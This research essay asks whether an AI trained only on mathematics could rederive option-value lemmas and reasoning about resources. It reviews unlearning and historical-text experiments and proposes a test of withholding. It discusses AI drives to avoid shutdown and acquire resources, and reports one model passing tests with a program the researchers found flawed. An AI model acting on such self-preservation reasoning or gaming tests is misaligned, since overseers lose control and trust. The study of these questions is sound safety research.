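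A system may never find a theorem that is already implicit in what it knows. The *deductive closure* of a body of knowledge is everything that follows logically from it. The closure of the axioms of set theory includes both lemmas, but it also includes the product of every pair of hundred-digit numbers, and people have worked out only a tiny fraction of those. Even short statements are too numerous to search. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10³⁹ strings of 30 symbols, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than two trillion times the age of the universe to finish. A mathematician, human or artificial, therefore has to choose what to look for, and a theorem that follows from known axioms may stay unproved for ever because nobody has a reason to look for it.

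This objection is weak against the lemmas, because a system will use them as steps in other proofs whether or not it thinks of them as facts about waiting. It is stronger against the models. A system needs some reason to be interested in agents before it will define one that can act now or later and compare what the agent gets in each case.

A training method that withholds one kind of knowledge from a system may prompt it to learn another. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. But if such a world contains keys, fuel or territory, an AI that acts in it will have plenty of reason to learn about resources.

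### The reply from ordinary mathematics

The reply to the objection is that mathematicians have long been interested in this kind of problem, independently of forestry. In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley set readers of the *Educational Times* a puzzle about a lottery. A player draws a ticket, looks at it, and either takes the prize or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws.

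Suppose there are four tickets, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. A player who can draw only once expects 2.50. If a second draw is allowed, she should keep a 3 or a 4 and draw again after a 1 or a 2. The remaining tickets are worth 3 on average after a 1, and about 2.67 after a 2, so she expects

(3 + 2.67 + 3 + 4) / 4 ≈ 3.17.

The right to decide after seeing the first ticket is therefore worth about 67 pence. Mathematicians now call such questions *optimal stopping* problems, and students study them in ordinary probability courses. The widget factory is one such problem, and the McDonald and Siegel rule solves another.

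The theory extends to *sequential decision problems*, in which an agent makes a series of choices and learns something between them. Statisticians need it to decide when to stop a medical trial, and engineers use it to control machines. If an AI is useful to them, they will ask it to solve these problems. The axioms alone don't prompt the AI to consider such problems, but these questions do, because the user has to specify the choices, the value of each outcome and what the agent will learn before the next choice.

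Developers could avoid this by accepting only questions in, say, number theory. But *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that with any system of this sort, someone has to translate useful tasks into exact problems that don't involve people, and it isn't obvious how to do this without help from a system that does understand people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that abstract puzzles reveal more about their makers when the makers design them to stand for human problems. The system can therefore learn more about what its users are trying to do from more useful questions.

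The reply seems right about models, but Cayley's puzzle also shows its limit. Taking the prize is irreversible, so anyone in 1875 could have read the lottery as advice about irreversible projects. Hart's advice to firms came more than sixty years later, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry's papers on wild land nearly a century later. Somebody first had to notice that felling a forest, like taking the prize, cannot be undone. A user who asks an AI about a forest makes that connection for it. To apply the idea to itself, the AI would also need to know that it runs on computers, that these cost money and use electricity, and that someone can turn them off.

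### What developers would have to remove

The lemmas turn up in many parts of mathematics that have nothing to do with waiting. The absolute value |x| is the larger of x and −x. If X is an uncertain quantity, and one treats X and −X as the payoffs of two plans, Jensen's inequality for the maximum becomes

E|X| ≥ |E[X]|.

In words, the average size of a quantity is at least the size of its average. This is a form of the triangle inequality, which mathematicians use all the time, for example to bound the error in an estimate.

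Conversely, the triangle inequality implies the lemma. The larger of x and y is half of x + y + |x − y|, and averaging this and applying the triangle inequality gives the lemma for two plans. We can then add further plans one at a time. In the earlier example of the wood, keeping it is either 40 better than developing it later or 60 worse. These differences have an average size of 50, but their average is −10, which has size 10. The quasi-option value is half the gap between 50 and 10, which is 20.

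A developer who deleted every statement of the lemma but kept the triangle inequality would achieve almost nothing, because the system could rederive the lemma in two lines. Deleting the triangle inequality too would remove much of analysis and probability.

The monotonicity of the maximum is just as hard to avoid. Suppose a bag holds 10 kilograms, and the items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kilograms and are worth 60, 45 and 45. If one could cut items up, the best load would be the first item and four fifths of another, worth 96. This looser rule also permits every load of whole items, so no load of whole items can be worth more than 96. Someone who has found that the two lighter items are worth 90 together then knows, without checking any other loads, that this load is within 6 of the best. This method, called *relaxation*, is a standard way of solving large problems in scheduling and transport.

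*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) uses the term *forget-closure* for what a developer would have to delete to remove a result: its direct statements and paraphrases, the lemmas that imply it, and longer chains of reasoning that lead back to it. Yang proposes removing this material to test whether a model can rediscover the result. He suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty whose dependencies are clear, or with a particular algorithm for finding one string of text inside another, and then checking that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. For the lemma about waiting, it would be hard to find an unrelated task in mathematics, because the lemma's forget-closure includes comparing numbers and taking averages.

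Other kinds of knowledge are easier to withhold. A post *on excluding dangerous information from training* argues for leaving out knowledge that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and suggests that the case holds for relatively narrow subfields. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes withholding the exact methods that developers use to test their systems. This can work because a system could not deduce from mathematics which tests a company has chosen, whereas it could rediscover a withheld theorem.

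The same essay warns that deleting all research on machine learning might make a model worse in general. There is some evidence that training on code improves reasoning, and technical papers might do the same. The premise about removal depends on how much harm of this kind removal would do, which differs a great deal between the lemmas, the models and the readings. The table roughly shows what each type of training material would contain.

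| Training material | Lemmas | Models of an agent acting over time | Readings about resources in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axioms of set theory | Provable in a few lines | Definable, if something prompts the system to define them | None |
| Research papers in pure mathematics | Used as routine steps | Common in probability, rare elsewhere | Few |
| Textbooks that include applied mathematics | Stated and proved | Set as exercises | Some, in examples about firms and machines |
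| General text from the web | Stated and proved | Explained at length | Many, including the argument about AI drives |

Developers cannot remove the lemmas from any useful mathematical system, and they could remove the models only by giving up much applied mathematics. But they could leave out most of the readings without affecting the mathematics, since a system can prove theorems without information about bank robbery or power stations. The premise that the results cannot be withheld is therefore true of the lemmas, mostly true of the models, and probably false of the readings.

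This holds for a system confined to mathematics, but less well for STEM AI. A system that designs chemical plants or electronics has to know what energy and materials can do, so it already has many of the concepts needed for the reading. It might still know very little about who owns the materials or how people would react if it took them.

### Whether a system is only repeating what it has read

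When a language model argues that it should avoid being turned off because it could not then achieve its goals, sceptics say it is repeating an argument from its training text. They consider this a simpler explanation than the idea that capable systems discover the argument for themselves. On this view, the model might even act on the argument in some future test, although it could never have reached the conclusion unaided. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives the sceptics some support, with evidence that text about AI in a model's training data affects how well the model behaves, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it.

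If the sceptics are right, the behaviour of general-purpose models is very weak evidence of what a system trained only on mathematics would derive. It also doesn't show that such a system would fail to derive the argument, just as copying an answer doesn't show that a student couldn't have worked it out. Even a system that does derive the argument need not act on it.

The sceptical view also gives developers a reason to leave writing about AI drives out of the training text, even if they cannot leave out the lemmas. Some people doubt this would help, arguing that a system with strong motives to seize power would keep them even if it had not been trained on a few essays. That seems plausible for an extremely capable system, but the omission could matter more for a less capable one, which might be able to follow the argument but not find it.

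Researchers could not achieve much by keeping quiet, because most writing about dangerous machines is science fiction. Developers would have to filter the fiction out of the training data as well. This would make a general-purpose model less useful, since people may want its help in understanding the risks of AI, but a system that only proves theorems would lose almost nothing.

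## Experiments on whether machines rederive what was withheld

Researchers have begun to test withholding by removing a known result from an AI model and checking whether the model can find it again. Their experiments concern computer algorithms and facts about people rather than option value, but they help show whether a result that was easy for people to find is also easy for a machine, and how much a developer would have to remove to keep the model from finding it.

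### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, chose 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network. Training a new model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they applied *unlearning* to existing models, which is further training meant to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest.

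The researchers removed one algorithm at a time. They first trained the model to answer questions about the algorithm as though it had never heard of it. To get natural-sounding answers for this training, they replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, asked the model about it, and put the real name back into the reply. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered questions about the algorithm and the problems it solves, and earned a reward only if a second model judged the answer readable and free of any knowledge of the algorithm. Training on about 20,000 unrelated examples helped to protect the model's other abilities. Afterwards, the three models showed no knowledge of the removed algorithm in 90 to 96 per cent of test answers, on average.

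Each model then had to write a program for a problem that the algorithm solves, within a time limit too short for slower methods. It could run code, try again for up to 20 rounds, and get comments on its failures from a copy of itself. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and step-by-step instructions in words. The table gives the average percentage of trials that succeeded.

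| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Zhao and colleagues compared this result with difficulty ratings from a competitive programming website. All 11 were among the 12 algorithms rated easier. The nine that no model recovered were the other easier one, all six rated harder, and two that had no rating.

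Five of the 11 algorithms that the models recovered find shortest routes. A shortest-route problem is a series of choices in which the best first step depends on the best steps after it. The mathematics of deciding when to wait has the same structure, but also allows for learning along the way. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, also works by repeated choice. At each number it compares extending the current run with starting a new one, and keeps the larger total. The three models recovered Kadane's algorithm in 83 to 98 per cent of trials. This is some evidence that machines can rederive simple models of an agent acting over time fairly easily, at least when asked to.

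The only easier algorithm that no model recovered was Boyer and Moore's majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It stores only one candidate and a count. The count goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't, and whenever the count is zero, the next item becomes the candidate. For example, the list B, A, A, C, A leaves A as the candidate. The method works because each other item can cancel at most one copy of the majority item. The program takes only a few lines, and the models wrote it correctly in 44 to 100 per cent of trials when given step-by-step instructions, but they never found it without a hint. A short algorithm can therefore still be hard to rediscover. One model submitted a program that checked 64 items chosen by a fixed formula. It passed the automatic tests, but Zhao and colleagues read the code, saw that it would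 fail on some lists, and didn't count it.

The proofs of the lemmas about options are just as short. But unlike the majority vote, the lemmas are routine steps in other proofs, so a machine is more likely to find them.

Comments on failed attempts made Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often but did not help it recover any additional algorithms. It succeeded in 20.5 per cent of trials without comments, 30.1 per cent with comments from its own copy and 36.6 per cent with comments from a stronger model, and recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in all three cases. Without comments, it sometimes stopped trying new approaches. In one trial it treated the required speed as a mistake and kept submitting the same slow program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that success may depend mainly on a model's initial approach, so that many fresh attempts would find more than long revision of one.

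A model that scored zero in 128 trials might still succeed occasionally. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance in each trial, it would fail all 128 more than half the time, but in 1,000 trials it would be more than 99 per cent likely to succeed at least once. Developers who want to withhold something from a widely used system therefore need a much lower success rate than this experiment could measure. On the other hand, the tests told the model when its program worked. Without that feedback, a system that came across the value of waiting by chance would also have to recognise it as worth remembering.

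### Limits of the experiment

Unlearning probably left some knowledge behind. All three models kept more knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm than of any other, and Gemma solved the Dijkstra problem more often after unlearning (88 per cent of trials) than before (52 per cent). Some of those successes may have come from memory. The models also kept closely related methods. In one successful trial, a model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm started from the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a slower method for a similar problem, and improved on it. Yang had proposed removing related methods too, but even with them in place, none of the three models recovered his example, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm for searching text, without a hint.

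Unlearning can also make a model worse at other tasks. Gemma originally solved 82 per cent of the problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for secondary-school students. After losing the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, it solved only 53 per cent. Its failure to recover that algorithm may partly reflect this damage. Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because leftover knowledge would raise the rate. But this kind of damage would lower it. Even before unlearning, neither Qwen model could write Strassen's method for multiplying matrices without a hint, so we can't use their later failures with it to judge the effect of removal.

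They tried larger models only in a milder test, which left the models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the algorithms' names. Average success fell from 94 to 76 per cent in a model with 27 billion parameters and from 99 to 78 per cent in one with 31 billion, although both still solved every problem at least sometimes. Part of the fall may be a side effect, because the blocked fragments also occur in ordinary words, and contest scores dropped by an average of 6 percentage points across the four models tested. But the fall was much larger for some algorithms than for others, which suggests that models partly rely on names to retrieve what they know. Removing only the phrase "option value" might therefore make a system use the idea less often without removing it.

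The strongest current systems can do far more mathematics than the models in the unlearning experiment. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 93 per cent of the same contest before the researchers blocked any names. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in physics, cites Olympiad-level reasoning and proofs of open questions that AI systems produced autonomously. A 4-billion-parameter model's failure therefore doesn't show that one of these systems would fail too.

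The task specified what the model should look for, which is the most important limit on what the experiment shows about withholding. The prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm described the shortest-route problem, stated the required speed, and asked for a new method. Nobody gave Weisbrod or Arrow such a prompt for option value. Shalyt and colleagues think that posing the right question is the main skill AI still lacks in physics, and they list no case in which an AI invented a new mathematical framework there. But they also mention programs that generate conjectures in graph theory and number theory, so machines can propose statements as well as prove them. Noticing that waiting can be worthwhile is also a much smaller step than inventing relativity. Their argument is therefore only weak evidence that a strong system would miss the idea of option value.

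### Models trained only on old text

Unlearning starts with a model that has already been trained on the answer. One can avoid this by training a model only on text from before the answer existed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and other documents from before 1931. They proposed testing such models on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They had already tested models of this kind on programming, by showing them a few Python programs and giving them 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems.

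The old-text models did much worse than models of the same design trained on web data, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoding program. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. That seems plausible, but changing one character in a program it was given is weak evidence.

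Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. Some documents were misdated, and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a filter to find such documents, but an earlier version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and describe his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Training the model to hold a conversation also introduced modern influences, because a present-day AI judged its answers. After this training, the earlier version answered in lists like those common on websites.

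Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) later took more care over this in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, with 7 billion parameters, on texts from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. When they taught it to answer questions, they accepted only answers whose words all came from a historical source passage or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still say that it is hard to remove every leak of later material. A developer who wanted a corpus of pure mathematics would face a similar problem with prefaces, historical notes and exercises about shopkeepers.

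These models are also not very capable, so their failures are hard to interpret. On a set of harder school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 28 per cent correctly and talkie 36 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-1900, a smaller model trained on text from before 1900, scored 24 per cent, about the same as guessing among four answers. Some of the weakness comes from poor scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. If such a model fails to discover something, the reason may be poor training text rather than the difficulty of the idea.

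Levine and colleagues mentioned several similar projects, including Machina Mirabilis, and planned much larger versions of their own model. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Deleting enough to prevent a deduction

A model may not remember a fact and still be able to work it out from other facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used the idea of deductive closure to define what a developer would have to delete. Suppose a model knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. With a rule about families, it can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child, so deleting only that last fact achieves little. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

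Write K for the facts a model knows, R for the rules by which it can combine them, and Ω(K, R) for their deductive closure. If an unlearning method deletes a set of facts U, it has *deeply unlearned* a fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

In words, k doesn't follow from the facts that remain. In the example, deleting the target fact and either of the two facts that support it is enough. There are often many sets of facts that could be deleted. Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, 400 family relationships between them, and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts they examined, they found between 6 and 17 sets that would work, each containing no unnecessary facts.

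They then tried four common unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods removed the target fact itself quite well, but they either left enough other facts to deduce it again or deleted more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts to remove a single target. The methods worked better on the larger models, so newer models may lose less.

Under this definition, a theorem is harder to remove than a fact about a family. The family rules can't produce a fact about Camila unless the model still has some facts about her relatives, but a theorem follows from the axioms. It stays in the closure no matter how many other theorems a developer deletes, unless she also removes an axiom or a rule of inference that every proof of it needs. Removing one that the two lemmas about options need would leave hardly any mathematics, so a developer can at most make the lemmas harder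 to find.

A model doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows, so researchers also have to measure which ones it reaches. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect question. An indirect question might ask which continent a man's country of citizenship is in, instead of asking for the country. They measured the proportional fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80 per cent of questions answered correctly before unlearning to 20 per cent afterwards would be a fall of 75 per cent. The table shows three of their 18 combinations, each with a different model and method.

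| Model | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Reasoning back from a false consequence | Ruling out the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.4 | 67.4 | −0.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.9 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 |

In the second row, the model lost four fifths of its accuracy on direct questions but none on questions that required it to reason backwards. In 17 of the 18 combinations, unlearning had less effect on at least one kind of indirect question than on direct ones. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the lowest of six scores will often be low by chance, and unlearning sometimes affected indirect questions more. A model may also remember that a man was European without deducing it from his nationality. Still, someone who tested only direct questions would often greatly overestimate how much a model had forgotten.

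Deleting everything that supports a fact would stop a model from deducing it but could ruin the model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for a less damaging way, using models with 27 and 31 billion parameters and facts from the Harry Potter books. To make a model forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, for example, one also has to deal with its knowledge of their parents. Their method searches for chains of facts that lead to the target fact and discards those that don't really support it. It then chooses which facts to delete so that every remaining chain is broken and the model's total confidence in the deleted facts is as low as possible.

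Suppose the model is 90 per cent confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 60 per cent confident that he is Ginny's, and 80 per cent confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 70 per cent confident that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts would remove a total confidence of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.0. Deleting only the two about Ginny would break both chains and remove only 1.3. Wang and colleagues report that removing only the target fact left it easy to infer, while removing supporting facts without restraint badly damaged the model's other abilities. Their selective method prevented the inference with less damage, but it works only on the chains that the search finds. They found more chains by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers than from the answers alone, and there may be others that neither approach would find.

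### An experiment on option value and resources

None of these experiments withheld the idea that waiting has value or that resources are useful. *Alignment Pretraining* is closer in subject, because it examined the effect of changing how much a model reads about AI. But its tests measured behaviour, so they did not show whether a model that had never read the argument about AI drives could work it out.

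A direct test would train models from scratch, since unlearning leaves some knowledge behind and can damage the rest. Talkie and TypewriterLM show that researchers can do this with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. One model would be trained only on pure mathematics, without any problems about stopping, betting or investing. Another would also be trained on applied mathematics, with firms and machines rewritten as abstract states and actions. A third would be trained on general text, because if it also failed a task, the other models' failure would not be evidence about withholding. All three would then attempt five tasks, with less guidance at each of the first three steps.

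| Task | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Prove | Jensen's inequality for the maximum, stated in full | A proof that a proof-checking program accepts |
| Decide | A two-period problem in symbols, including what the agent will learn and when | The best choice, whether that is to wait or to commit |
| Generalise | Many solved problems of this kind, and a request for any theorem worth proving | A correct condition for when waiting has value |
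| Acquire | The written rules of a simulated world, where unnamed tokens cost something now and allow more actions later | Taking the tokens for goals that justify their cost and leaving them otherwise |
| Apply | Plain facts about forests, electricity or its own hardware, added one at a time | Using an earlier result to draw a conclusion about them |

The decisions would have to include cases where waiting is wrong. A model that had only learned to prefer waiting would answer correctly when the owner of the wood gets 10 from developing now, but incorrectly when she gets 25. The researchers should also include cases where only development brings information and cases where a rival may act first. For the fourth task, the model should get the rules in writing and act only once. If it could practise, it might learn from its rewards that tokens are useful, and success would not show that it had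 derived anything. The fifth task would measure how many facts about the world a system needs before it can connect the mathematics to a forest or to itself.

Zhao and colleagues ran each unlearning algorithm only once on each model, so they could not tell how much their results would vary between runs. A new experiment should repeat the training several times and use thousands of fresh attempts at each task. It should also include models of several sizes, because if the gap shrinks quickly with size, developers would learn little from it about what they could withhold from a much larger system.

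If it is impossible to withhold these results from a mathematical system, the model trained on pure mathematics should do almost as well as the general one on all five tasks, allowing for any difference in overall ability. If the model can derive the results but has no reason to look for them, it should do well on the first two tasks and much worse on the third, which doesn't specify what to prove. A model that did well on the first three tasks but failed the last could do the mathematics but not apply it to the world.

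Researchers could run part of this experiment more cheaply with a model trained only on old text. A cutoff at the end of 1930 excludes Hosiasson's 1931 paper on the value of evidence, Hart's work on flexible firms and everything economists have written about option value and wild land. Such a model could attempt the first three tasks, if it were capable enough and no later text had leaked into its training data. The experiment would not fairly test whether a machine could discover the use of resources, because books and newspapers of the time often describe people saving money and storing food for the winter.
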